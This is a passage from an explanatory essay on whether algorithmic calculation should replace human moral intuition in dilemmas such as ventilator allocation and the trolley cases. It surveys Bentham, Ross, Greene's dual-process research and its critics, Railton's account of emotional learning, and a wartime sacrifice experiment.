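# Should Algorithms Replace Human Moral Intuition in High-Stakes Dilemmas?

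## What intuition and calculation are, and what replacing one with the other would mean

An algorithmic moral judgement is a verdict on a moral question that comes from a hand-written formula, a statistical model fitted to human choices, or a language model. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) lists decisions that such verdicts now affect: who deserves a kidney transplant, whose safety comes first in a traffic collision and who goes to jail. People have mostly settled these questions by intuition, and many still want a human to settle them. The dispute over whether a formula should take over goes back at least to the eighteenth century, when philosophers argued about whether anyone can work out what is right by adding things up.

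### Dilemmas and intuitions

In the strict philosophical sense given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces a moral dilemma when they ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's example of a borrowed weapon doesn't meet this definition, because keeping the weapon from an owner who has gone out of his mind plainly matters more than returning it on time. A case in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* seems to meet it. A concentration camp guard tells a mother to pick which of her two children will die, and adds that both will die if she refuses. Ranking moral rules cannot help her, since the same rule gives her equal reason to save each child.

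Doctors and judges need a wider definition of a moral dilemma, because they often cannot tell whether one requirement overrides the other. The wider definition covers any choice in which every option harms or wrongs someone. The usual example is sharing out a scarce resource, where whoever comes second in the queue loses out.

A moral intuition is a judgement that an act is right or wrong, made without conscious reasoning and often with feeling. In *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) illustrated this with a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and tell nobody. Most people who hear the story immediately say the siblings did wrong, then look for reasons. They find that the story rules each reason out, and often end up insisting that they just know it was wrong. Haidt concluded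 that intuitions usually cause moral judgements and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards, to justify them. He was describing how people judge, not how they ought to, and he cited evidence that following intuitions often leads to poor or disastrous results in public policy.

Explicit calculation means reaching a verdict by stating the relevant factors, giving them weights and combining them by a fixed rule. It is narrower than reasoning. A hospital ethics committee that argues for an hour and then votes has reasoned, but it has not calculated, because nobody fixed the weights beforehand. (Some psychologists go further and trace intuition and calculation to two separate mental processes, an idea known as dual-process theory.)

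### Bentham's sum and Ross's objection

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best overall outcome. Utilitarianism is the version that counts total well-being. Neither definition settles what makes an outcome good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* splits classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of them independent of one another, and notes that even an absurd theory that judges acts by whether they increase the number of goats in Texas would be consequentialist in the broad sense. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better outcome. In experiments on sacrificial dilemmas, where harming a few people would spare more, the "utilitarian answer" is the one that accepts the harm, whatever the reasons behind it, so people who give it need not be utilitarians.

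Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form, described the calculation in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). Whoever is judging an act starts with one person it affects and values each of that person's pleasures and pains by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. They also consider its fecundity, the chance that more of the same will follow, and its purity, the chance that the opposite will not. They subtract the pains from the pleasures, repeat this for everyone else affected, and sum the balances, which brings in the seventh factor, the number of people. Bentham offered this as a standard and thought a real decision was more exact the closer it came to the full procedure, though he did not expect anyone to go through it all before every judgement.

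The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross denied that any such sum could settle a conflict of duties. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), his basic unit is the prima facie duty, a consideration that counts for or against an act and decides the matter unless something weightier opposes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) identifies five basic ones in his work: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return favours, to promote the general good, and not to harm. Ross thought the duty not to harm was weightier than the duty to do good, but he did not say by how much, and he did not think anyone could give general rules for weighing duties.

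Ross's best-known argument against utilitarianism uses a numerical example. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. If only the total matters, one ought to break the promise, and Ross doubted that anyone really believes this. Utilitarians reply that these totals leave out general trust, which keeping the promise strengthens by some amount *x* and breaking it weakens by some amount *y*. Ross answered that the example can be adjusted to include these effects. Let the immediate good from breaking the promise be 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. After subtracting the lost trust, breaking it yields 1,000 + *x* + *z*, against 1,000 + *x* for keeping it. The utilitarian must still conclude that one ought to break the promise, however small *z* is.

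Ross thought a person should study the situation as fully as possible and then judge. He quoted Aristotle's remark that "the decision rests with perception", and he called this sense of duty "highly fallible" but the only guide there is. His perception differs from Haidt's flash of feeling because it comes after the fullest reflection a person can manage. The two are alike only in that no fixed rule determines the verdict. An experiment that records snap reactions therefore tests Haidt's kind of intuition more directly than Ross's.

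Ross also pointed out that his opponents face the same difficulty. Anyone choosing between producing knowledge and producing pleasure must rely on an opinion about which is the greater good, and no calculation supplies that opinion.

### One ventilator, two patients

For example, a hospital might have one free ventilator and two patients who will both die without it. The older patient has an 80 per cent chance of surviving on the ventilator and could then expect to live 10 more years. The younger patient has a 50 per cent chance and could expect 40 more.

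| What the rule counts | Older patient | Younger patient | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 0.8 | 0.5 | Older |
| Expected life-years | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | Younger |
| Expected life-years, counting at most 5 per survivor | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | Older |

"Save the most lives" and "save the most life-years" select different patients. Capping the number of years that count can reverse the life-years result. That rule selects the older patient if the cap is below 16 years and the younger patient if it is above 16.

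If the two aims are combined into one score, the choice of patient depends on how they are weighted. Let each patient's score be *w* times the chance of survival, plus (1 − *w*) times the expected life-years divided by 40, so that both parts run from 0 to 1. The younger patient scores 0.5 whatever *w* is. The older patient scores 0.2 + 0.6*w*, and so gets the ventilator only if *w* is above one half. Even a seemingly technical change, dividing the life-years by 20 instead of 40, raises that threshold to two thirds. People who agree on the arithmetic will still disagree about what to count and how heavily, and someone has to decide that before the scores can be calculated.

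Real cases are harder because the weights may depend on one another. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, an article by researchers at Duke University and the University of Guelph, gives an example involving kidney patients. Many people see having several dependent children as a reason to favour a patient, but it may count for less, or for nothing, if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. A formula with one fixed weight per child cannot account for this. It needs an extra term for that combination, and another for each further combination people identify.

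### What would do the judging, and how much of it

The ventilator score is a hand-written formula. A person or a committee picks the features and weights, which anyone can read and object to. The drawback of this openness is that somebody has to defend the choice of principles, and moral theorists disagree about which ones to use.

A model fitted to human choices gets its weights from data. Researchers might show a thousand people many pairs of ventilator patients, record whom they would treat, and find the value of *w* that best predicts the answers. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* describes a more elaborate method. Researchers ask people which features should and should not count, construct cases in which those features conflict, train a model on the verdicts, and then try to correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias. They aim to predict what people would judge if they were better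 informed and thinking clearly. The paper treats this prediction as evidence of what is right, not as a definition of it.

Developers train language models on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to answer requests. Nobody writes down a weight for survival or life-years that a user could look up. A language model also produces reasons for its verdict, but it may be hard to tell whether those reasons had anything to do with the verdict. This is the problem of moral competence, which means producing morally appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations.

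Any of these algorithms could take over some or all of the decision. In the most limited role, the algorithm only advises. The bioethics article describes a transplant surgeon who had to choose a kidney recipient within minutes of waking at 3 a.m. A model trained on the surgeon's own earlier judgements could offer a check. Agreement would justify more confidence, and disagreement would be a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there was time. But "the doctor still has to decide". In a stronger role, the algorithm's verdict takes effect unless a person overrides it. In the strongest, the algorithm decides alone. Bonnefon and colleagues expect machines to make dangerous decisions without human supervision in few settings other than fully autonomous driving.

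One of these arrangements can turn into another in practice. If the staff have ninety seconds per case and never override the algorithm, it is in effect deciding alone. Full replacement doesn't remove human moral judgement either. The people who chose the algorithm's features and weights, or the human choices it learns from, made their judgements earlier, about patients they would never meet.

### Consistency, bias and correctness

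Much of the case for algorithms rests on the claim that they are more consistent and less biased than people, which does not by itself show that they are more often right. Consistency means giving the same verdict in cases that are alike in every morally relevant way. Bias is the systematic influence on judgement of a feature that should not matter, such as a patient's looks. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, either between judges or by one judge over time. Tossing a coin to decide which of two patients gets the ventilator is free of bias but pure noise, though many people would think it fair if the patients' claims were equal.

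A computer running a fixed formula has no noise, because the same inputs always give the same output. But the formula can still be morally inconsistent, meaning that it treats like cases differently. The rule "treat the taller patient" is repeatable, but it gives different treatment to two patients who differ only in height. A rule can also be consistent and still be wrong. An example is "always give the ventilator to the patient it is less likely to save", which treats like cases alike and ignores looks, race and wealth.

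Logicians use the word "consistent" differently. The philosopher Ruth Marcus called a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people could always obey all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a defence lawyer's duties of confidentiality and of candour to the court are consistent in this sense, since there could be a world without perjury. The two duties still conflict for a lawyer whose client has just lied on the stand.

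People sometimes disagree about whether a pattern in human judgement is a bias. Suppose the older patient is already on the ventilator when the younger one arrives. Many people would refuse to disconnect the older patient, even if they would have chosen the younger one had the ventilator been free. Psychologists call the tendency to treat harm from action as worse than equal harm from inaction "omission bias", which implies that it is a mistake. But Ross held that the duty not to harm is weightier than the duty to help, so in his view morality requires some difference of this kind.

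### The two rival arguments

The argument from consistency is the main case for calculation:

1. A verdict in a dilemma should not vary with features that do not matter morally.
2. Intuitive verdicts do vary with such features, and they also scatter between judges and from one day to the next.
3. An explicit calculation gives the same output for the same inputs, and its designers can leave out the features that should not matter.
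4. The features and weights in the calculation track what does matter at least as well as intuition does.
5. So in high-stakes dilemmas explicit calculation should take the place of intuition.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* supports the claim about intuitive verdicts by listing the faults of ignorance, forgetfulness, confusion, strong emotion and favouritism, and by noting that people judge the same act differently on different days and under different wordings. The size of these effects has to be measured. The paper also stresses that it is not imposing an outside standard, since people readily accuse their opponents of these faults. Leaving out features that should not affect a decision is harder than it sounds, because a postcode can stand in for race or wealth.

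The claim that the calculation tracks what matters is a moral one, and the ventilator example shows how open to dispute it is. Some defenders of calculation challenge intuition with a debunking argument, which uses the process that produced a belief as a reason to trust it less. Ross himself conceded that some strongly felt moral repulsions might be relics of forgotten taboos.

The argument from information runs the other way:

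1. Some features that matter in a dilemma are ones that nobody has managed to list or weigh in advance.
2. Moral intuitions, including emotional ones, respond to some of those features.
3. An explicit calculation responds only to the features that its designers put into it.
4. So a calculation that takes the place of intuition loses morally relevant information.
5. In high-stakes dilemmas that loss outweighs any gain in consistency.
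6. So in those dilemmas intuition should keep its place.

Some philosophers think that moral intuitions carry information. Ross regarded the convictions of thoughtful people as the product of many generations' reflection, and as the data of ethics in the way that sense-perceptions are the data of science. He accepted that some would prove illusory, but only because they conflicted with other convictions that stood up better to reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* quotes a more recent account by the philosopher Peter Railton, who describes "a flexible learning system" that keeps updating a person's sense of what is good and bad in a situation. On his account, a nurse's unease about a decision could reflect years of cases that she could not put into words.

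The premise that a calculation responds only to what its designers put in fits hand-written formulas well, but newer algorithms less well. A model trained on thousands of human verdicts, or on a large part of everything people have written, may pick up features that no designer listed. But people may be unable to tell which features affected its output, which would make it hard to check that it ignored the ones that should not count.

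## The footbridge dilemma: whether an emotional refusal is evidence

Intuition and calculation conflict most sharply in a pair of cases that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading towards five workmen. You can save them only by hitting a switch that sends the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one workman. In the footbridge dilemma, you are standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large stranger. The only way to save the five is to push him off so that his body stops the trolley, which will kill him.

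Most people judge it acceptable to hit the switch but wrong to push the stranger. A rule that only counts deaths treats the two cases the same, since each sets one death against five. Either the rule leaves out something that matters, or most people are wrong about the footbridge. Greene (2017) notes in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that this pattern appears in a wide range of cultures, although very few people can justify it coherently.

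Philosophers have tried to find a principle that distinguishes the two cases. The best known is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that an intended harm is harder to justify than an equal harm that is merely foreseen as a side effect. The stranger's body stops the trolley, so the rescue depends on hitting him. The workman on the other track contributes nothing to the rescue, since the five would still be safe if he jumped clear. But Berker (2009) observes in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that for nearly every principle that fits the two cases, someone has invented another case in which it gives an answer that seems wrong.

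### The dual-process theory and the brain scans

The psychologist Joshua Greene asked what produces the two answers rather than what justifies them. In his dual-process theory, moral judgements depend on two competing kinds of mental process. Emotional processes are fast and push a person directly towards or away from an act. Controlled reasoning is slower and more flexible, and people also use it to plan and solve problems. The thought of shoving a man to his death sets off a strong emotional reaction, which usually outweighs the reasoning that five deaths are worse than one. People don't react as strongly to the thought of hitting a switch, so they follow the reasoning.

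Greene and his colleagues looked for these processes with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks oxygenated blood in the brain as a sign of neural activity. The readings are too noisy to compare just two dilemmas, so the researchers sorted a few dozen into "personal" and "impersonal" ones. A dilemma counted as personal if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm to particular people and did not merely deflect an existing threat onto them. In two experiments published in 2001, the researchers scanned two groups of nine people as they read the dilemmas, mixed with non-moral questions such as which way to steer a turnip harvester. Participants had up to 46 seconds to read each one and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". For a 2004 study, the researchers scanned 32 more people and analysed their results together with those of nine earlier participants.

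Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that researchers associate with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and, in the larger study, the amygdala. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in two areas associated with reasoning, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe. In the harder personal dilemmas, greater activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was associated with utilitarian answers.

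These results fit the theory, but many brain areas have several functions. Berker points out that activity in the posterior cingulate, supposedly an emotional area, also predicted utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas. In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale (2020) reviewed the six areas that Greene assigns to emotion and found that researchers tie only one, the posterior cingulate, to emotion alone. Greene also lists that area among the reasoning areas.

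The researchers also timed the answers. If people have to overcome an emotional reaction before they can approve of a personal harm, they should take longer to approve than to refuse. The 2001 figures seemed to confirm this, with an average of 6.8 seconds for approvals and 5.0 for refusals. But some of the personal cases were hardly dilemmas. In one, participants judged whether it was appropriate to push a hated boss off a building to get him out of one's life. Nearly everyone refuses quickly, which lowers the average time for all refusals.

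Suppose ten people each take 3 seconds to refuse to push the boss. The same ten then split evenly on the footbridge case, each taking 7 seconds to answer. The average approval takes 7 seconds and the average refusal takes (10 × 3 + 5 × 7) ÷ 15, or about 4.3 seconds, even though approving took no longer than refusing in the footbridge case. When Greene and his colleagues later left out cases like the boss, they found no reliable difference in response times. Berker also cites a 2009 reanalysis by Jonathan McGuire and colleagues, who concluded that the original data went against the prediction.

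### Interfering with reasoning and emotion

Brain scans show only which activity accompanies which judgement. To find out what causes what, researchers have to interfere with one of the processes. In a 2008 study, Greene and his colleagues gave people a demanding mental task while they answered difficult personal dilemmas. If controlled reasoning produces utilitarian answers, interfering with it should make those answers slower and less common. The task slowed utilitarian answers but not refusals, and people gave utilitarian answers no less often. Greene's team suggested that participants were trying to overcome the interference. Adina Roskies and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong replied that this explanation makes sense only if participants knew in advance which answer they wanted to reach.

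Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno tried changing people's emotions. Those who had just watched a comedy clip were more likely to approve of pushing the stranger than those who had watched a dull documentary. The comedy made no comparable difference in the switch dilemma.

In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues put Greene's dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area important for emotion. The patients approved of personal harms more often than the comparison groups did. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions*, such results suggest that emotion normally helps cause the refusal. But as two critics pointed out, the patients also had damage to part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which Greene's theory links to reasoning. That makes it harder to attribute their answers to lost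 emotion alone.

Many patients with this kind of damage also make decisions in their own lives that are disastrous by almost any moral standard. Berker thinks this makes them an awkward example for anyone who wants people to discount their emotional reactions.

There is fairly good evidence that emotion contributes to the refusal. The evidence that utilitarian answers come from careful reasoning is weaker, since people can reach those answers in other ways.

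### Why people accept the sacrifice

Someone might approve of pushing the stranger because they care equally about all six people or because they don't much mind pushing him, and they would press the same button either way. Greene's early experiments did little to separate these motives. An "appropriate" answer to the boss dilemma was counted as going against emotion, but killing someone for one's own convenience is not utilitarian. When Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify 41 of the dilemmas, a majority saw a choice between a consequentialist and a deontological option in only 15 of them.

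Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) later examined the motives more directly in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good*. Utilitarians are supposed to count everyone's well-being equally, including that of distant strangers. Yet in these studies, people who accepted more sacrifices tended to score higher on psychopathic traits, give less money to charity and identify less with humanity as a whole. They were also no more likely than others to give the utilitarian answer to questions about helping distant people in need.

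These are tendencies across groups, and some people who would push the stranger are no doubt sincere utilitarians. The finding also doesn't show that pushing him is wrong. But it does mean that researchers cannot treat a utilitarian answer as a sign of impartial reasoning, because a person with little aversion to harming others may have no strong reaction to overcome.

If some utilitarian answers come from indifference, the process behind those answers is no better than the one behind the refusals. A defender of calculation then can't claim that utilitarian answers deserve more trust because of how people reach them, and would have to argue that the reasoning for the sacrifice deserves trust, whatever leads particular people to accept it.

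### Two versions of the debunking argument

Peter Singer, a prominent utilitarian philosopher, thought that Greene's early experiments gave people a reason to distrust their refusal. His argument in *Ethics and intuitions* (2005) goes roughly as follows:

1. For most of human evolution, people could be violent only at close quarters, for example by hitting, pushing or strangling someone.
2. They therefore developed immediate emotional reactions to close, personal violence.
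3. People have been able to kill by throwing a switch for only a couple of centuries, so the thought of doing so sets off no such reaction.
4. It makes no moral difference whether a method of killing is ancient or modern.
5. So the stronger reaction to the footbridge is no reason to think that pushing the stranger is worse than hitting the switch.

Evolutionary history alone cannot discredit the refusal. Berker points out that our capacities for consequentialist judgement, mathematics and science presumably evolved too, directly or indirectly. If an evolved origin were enough to discredit a judgement, it would discredit the judgements we make with all of these capacities. Singer's argument therefore depends on the claim that the method of killing makes no moral difference.

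Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, argued instead from the conditions under which each process is reliable. He compares the mind to a camera that has automatic settings for ordinary scenes and a manual mode for unusual ones. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, sets out the argument in detail. It comes to this:

1. Automatic emotional reactions mainly support deontological judgements, such as the refusal to push the stranger, and controlled reasoning mainly supports consequentialist ones.
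2. Automatic reactions work well only when trial and error has shaped them, whether through genes, culture or personal experience.
3. An unfamiliar problem is one with which people have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience".
4. It would be a "cognitive miracle" if people had reliable instincts about unfamiliar problems, so they should rely less on automatic reactions there and more on controlled reasoning.
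5. The footbridge dilemma is an unfamiliar problem.
6. So people should give less weight to their refusal to push the stranger.

Greene suspects that a problem is unfamiliar if it arises from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do but not about the non-moral facts. His examples include climate change, global terrorism and bioethics. His conclusion therefore applies well beyond trolley cases, to many of the questions on which governments and hospitals have to make rules.

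### What the brain research adds

Berker was answering Singer's article and Greene's earlier papers, which shared the claim that the refusal responds to morally unimportant features. He argues that the brain research adds nothing to this argument. The claim that physical closeness is morally irrelevant is a moral judgement, which a brain scan cannot establish. Anyone who accepts that judgement already has a reason to distrust a verdict that depends on closeness, whether emotion or reasoning produced it.

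It is also unclear which features of the dilemma make people refuse. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant lazy Susan in the path of a trolley. Pushing the lazy Susan swings them to safety but rams it into a bystander, who dies. This is a personal harm by Greene's criteria because it creates a new threat to a particular person, but Kamm judges it permissible. Greene later admitted his criteria were wrong. By 2014 he had concluded that people respond partly to "personal force", meaning that the agent harms the victim with the force of their own muscles, and partly to whether the victim is harmed as a means or as a side effect.

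Few philosophers would defend personal force as morally important in itself, but many would defend the distinction between means and side effects, which the doctrine of double effect relies on. If both influence the refusal, the influence of personal force is some reason to give the refusal less weight, but not to dismiss it. The same test applies to the utilitarian answer. A deontologist can object that adding up lives ignores something that matters, namely that the six people are separate and one person's loss is not made good by another's gain.

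Berker allows brain research an indirect role. Suppose a brain area active during the footbridge dilemma is also one that people use to tell intended from unintended actions in non-moral cases. Researchers would then have a hint about which feature of the dilemma to look for, but they would still need moral argument to decide whether that feature matters.

Lott thinks Greene's 2014 argument runs into a problem similar to the one Berker raised, even though it does not begin by calling any feature irrelevant. Greene maintains that the doctrine of double effect merely summarises people's automatic reactions, and that philosophers who appeal to it are rationalising. Lott agrees that a summary of reactions would be a poor defence of them, but replies that philosophers have offered better ones. Warren Quinn, for example, argued that someone who harms a person as a means treats that person as material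 for their own plans. This violates an ideal of people as equals, each of whom exists only for purposes they can share. The case for the distinction therefore depends on whether a defence like Quinn's succeeds, and we can judge that without knowing what goes on in people's brains.

Lott makes the same point about a simpler argument, which Greene calls the "direct route" from science to ethics. In Greene's example, Joe and Jane are siblings who grew up apart, met as adults and fell in love, and they take precautions against having children. Greene says people should not condemn them if the condemnation comes only from an emotional reaction that evolved to prevent birth defects and there is no other reason for it. Lott replies that the question is whether there is another reason. If there is, the origin of the reaction cannot cancel that reason, and if there isn't, people should drop the condemnation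 whatever its origin.

This defends deontology better than it defends intuition. Lott holds that being inclined to condemn something does not justify condemning it. Anyone who agrees cannot offer the bare refusal to push the stranger as evidence that pushing him is wrong. W. D. Ross could, because he treated the convictions of thoughtful people as the data of ethics, but this also gave him a good reason to ask how reliable those convictions were. Psychology could therefore matter to Ross. He could not use it to determine which verdict was right, but it might help him decide how much weight to give a verdict when the other arguments were inconclusive.

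### How much experience is enough

Greene's argument also requires some way to tell when a problem is unfamiliar. One of his examples is learning to drive. Dale replies that learners already know how to coordinate their hands and eyes and judge distances, and that most have spent years as passengers. Greene also says that culture has taught people to fear guns, another recent invention, so it isn't clear why culture could not have prepared them for cars. But no decision exactly repeats an earlier one. Even with an ancient disease, patients have different histories and the available treatments change. Since every problem has some novelty and some connection to past experience, the presence of either can't settle whether it is unfamiliar.

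Dale finds no convincing threshold between these extremes, and he thinks any threshold would have to vary from person to person. The daughter of two climate scientists may have grown up thinking about the long-term survival of the planet, while her friend has barely considered it. Dale concludes that philosophers should abandon the idea of unfamiliarity.

That seems too strong, since Greene could do without a threshold and say that the less relevant experience people have of a problem, the less weight their reactions deserve. Thinking about a problem also differs from learning by trial and error. The scientists' daughter may have discussed climate policy all her life without choosing a policy and seeing how it turned out. But the criticism does show that Greene's advice is hard to follow. People have limited insight into their own mental processes, so someone who feels sure about a case may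 be unable to tell whether the feeling comes from long experience or from something else.

### Railton's case for emotional learning

Railton (2014) draws on neuroscience in *The affective dog and its rational tale* to argue that emotion is a flexible learning system. His account challenges the debunking arguments' portrayal of emotional reactions as crude and fixed.

Railton applies this to Haidt's story of a brother and sister who sleep together. People go on condemning the siblings even when the reasons they give fail. Greene reports Railton's answer that the siblings behaved recklessly even though things turned out well. They were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, and surviving Russian roulette doesn't make it sensible to play. People who condemn the siblings may be responding to that risk without being able to explain this to an experimenter.

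He also describes a fictional defence lawyer who presents strong evidence to a jury but senses that she is losing them. Over the trial, this feeling persuades her to give up her usual detached style and speak from the heart, and she wins. The feeling drew on years of dealing with people and was neither instant nor fixed, and she thought about it before acting on it.

Something similar might explain part of the reaction to the footbridge. In real life, shoving somebody in front of a trolley is very unlikely to save anyone. Berker describes a 2009 experiment by Greene and colleagues in which many participants did not fully accept that killing one person was certain to save the five. The less they accepted it, the more likely they were to judge the act wrong. Some of them were apparently judging a more realistic situation than the one described, in which a consequentialist might also refuse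 to push.

Railton also found in informal surveys that most people approve of pushing an innocent person in at least one case. A terrorist with a bomb is about to board a crowded bus, and a passenger saves everyone else by pushing a bystander into him, so that the explosion kills only those two. Informal surveys are weak evidence, and the case differs from the footbridge in several ways, including that the passenger's own life is at stake. But if the result holds up, people are not reacting only to the push.

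### Greene's reply: how rats learn

Greene had earlier suggested that the aversion to personal harm was innate, but by 2017 he accepted that learning plays the dominant role in shaping such intuitions. But he argues that the kind of learning involved explains why the footbridge dilemma misleads people. He bases this reply on a distinction from computer science between model-free and model-based learning, which the psychologists Molly Crockett and Fiery Cushman had separately applied to moral judgement.

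A model-free learner attaches a value directly to each action in each situation, and raises or lowers it according to what follows. Greene gives the example of a rat that turns right out of a red room and finds cheese. A simple version of the rule is

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value).

Suppose the cheese is worth 10, the learning rate is one half and the rat starts with no preference. After one success, turning right in the red room has a value of 0 + ½ × (10 − 0) = 5. After a second, its value is 5 + ½ × (10 − 5) = 7.5. Reaching the red room is now a reward in itself. If the rat gets there by turning left out of a blue room, that turn gains a value of ½ × 7.5 = 3.75. The rat can learn its way through a whole maze by repeating this process. It never needs to know where the cheese is, because it only has to do what feels best in the room it is in.

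A model-based learner builds a map of which actions lead to which results, then chooses by looking ahead along possible routes and comparing where they end. This takes more memory and computation, and each additional step is another chance to make a mistake, but it makes adapting to change easier. If an experimenter moves the cheese, a rat with a map can correct one entry and plan a new route. A rat that relies on stored values may have to relearn the maze while its old habits interfere.

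Researchers have shown the difference between model-free and model-based learning by training hungry rats to press a lever for food. They then let the rats eat until they lose interest in food, and put them back by the lever. Under some conditions the rats start pressing again. A model-free learner would do this, because the lever keeps the value it gained when the rat was hungry. A model-based learner wouldn't press, because it would work out that the lever produces food it no longer wants.

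Greene concludes from this that a good intuition must meet two conditions. People need to have learned it from *representative data*, meaning cases similar enough to the ones they now face. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but perhaps not for ice fishing in Manitoba. They also need *value-aligned training*, in which the feedback rewards what they care about. If a rat's favourite food contains a slow poison it cannot taste, the rat learns from every meal to eat more of the food that is killing it. A rat with a map would make the same mistake unless it could add the poison to its map.

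The footbridge dilemma fails the condition on data. People have probably learned to recoil from violence because violent acts hurt their victims and bring punishment on those who commit them. In the dilemma, they must assume that violence will, just this once, have the best possible outcome. Greene thinks their feelings cannot adjust to this. A person can override their horror at the thought of pushing the stranger but cannot make it disappear. The learning Railton describes may be flexible while an intuition is forming but still produce an inflexible reaction at the moment of decision.

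Intuitions about public controversies are more likely to fail the condition on training. People often learn their views on abortion or capital punishment from the approval of their own group, which rewards loyalty whether or not the group is right. Greene illustrates this with Railton's example of a lawyer whose client belongs to a disadvantaged minority. A prosecutor even better attuned to the jury could use the same skill to play on its prejudices and get an innocent man convicted.

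### What Greene and Railton still dispute

Railton accepts that intuitions can only be as good as the experience behind them, and that they go wrong if that experience is unrepresentative or biased. Greene therefore describes their remaining disagreement as one of emphasis. Railton stresses how much people's feelings reflect learning, while Greene thinks people trust their intuitions far too much. His reason is that he wants moral philosophy to settle disputes, and intuitions conflict in disputes. When two groups have opposite intuitions about the same question, at least one of them is wrong. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues, much as Greene does, that philosophers who appeal to an intuition should explain why it is trustworthy, even if a sophisticated learning process produced it.

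Greene goes further and claims that the distinction between the two kinds of learning supports consequentialism. A model-based learner values actions for what they lead to, and consequentialists think that this is ultimately the only thing that makes an action right. But a model shows only where each action leads, not that outcomes are all that matter. Greene concedes that every moral view rests somewhere on a bare judgement of value, and that his own rests on judgements like "happiness is good". A deontologist can use the same model, agree that pushing the stranger saves four more lives, and still hold that it wrongs him.

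Whether the refusal counts as evidence depends partly on what people have learned from experience. If they have learned only that shoving people usually turns out badly, the refusal rests on predicting a bad outcome, and a dilemma that guarantees a good one removes that basis. If they have also learned to recognise when one person is using another, the guarantee does not affect that part of the reaction, because the stranger is still being used. Greene's claim that the feeling is a prediction is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. They show that emotion contributes to the refusal and that personal force and the use of a victim as a means both make it stronger. Either kind of learning could produce those results.

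## A wartime sacrifice experiment: how consistent moral intuitions are

The footbridge dilemma offers only two options, so people's answers reveal little about how they weigh one life against another. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) wrote a dilemma with intermediate options and repeatedly changed its numbers to test whether each person's answers were consistent. Much of the case for calculation rests on the claim that intuitive answers are inconsistent.

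### The war dilemma

In the scenario, countries A and B have been at war for years. B's rulers started the war against the will of its civilians, and A is now certain to win. A can keep fighting with conventional weapons, which kills soldiers on both sides, all of them conscripts, or it can bomb B's civilians to make B surrender sooner. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if A drops no bombs. If the bombing kills 4 million civilians, B surrenders at once and almost no soldiers die. A can also stop partway, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. The researchers asked people to choose what they *felt* was morally right, even if they thought something else.

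The utilitarian answer is to kill all 4 million civilians, because that leaves the fewest dead, and the deontological answer is to kill none. Any number in between is a compromise that spares some civilians and saves some soldiers.

In 2016 the researchers recruited 1,745 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged 21 versions of the dilemma. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Six versions offered only the two extremes. Everyone also judged the same 21 versions with one fact changed. For 845 people, the civilians had supported the war, and for the other 900, the soldiers had volunteered.

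Seventy-one per cent of people made at least one compromise. The more soldiers each civilian death saved, the larger the share of soldiers people wanted to save. They also accepted more civilian deaths when the civilians had supported the war, and fewer when the soldiers had volunteered. Sixty-nine per cent of participants gave no answers that went against this pattern. The researchers also created simulated people by taking the answer to each version from a randomly chosen participant, and fewer than 1 per cent of them were as consistent.

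The researchers also fitted a formula to the average answers. With its estimates rounded and lives counted in millions, the rightness of an option in the original story is

√(0.6 × civilians spared) + √(0.4 × soldiers saved).

| Civilians killed | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved | Rightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 2.12 |
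| 4 | 0 | 6 | 1.55 |

Because the formula uses square roots, each additional million lives saved in one group adds less to the score than the million before, so the middle option scores higher than either extreme. If killing only 2 million civilians would save all 6 million soldiers, the highest-scoring option is to save two thirds of the soldiers instead of half. The weight on civilians was about 0.8 when the soldiers had volunteered and about 0.5 when the civilians had supported the war.

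This average may not describe anyone, because a group split evenly between the two extremes would also average to the middle. To find out whether individuals weighed lives consistently, the researchers had to compare each person's answers with one another.

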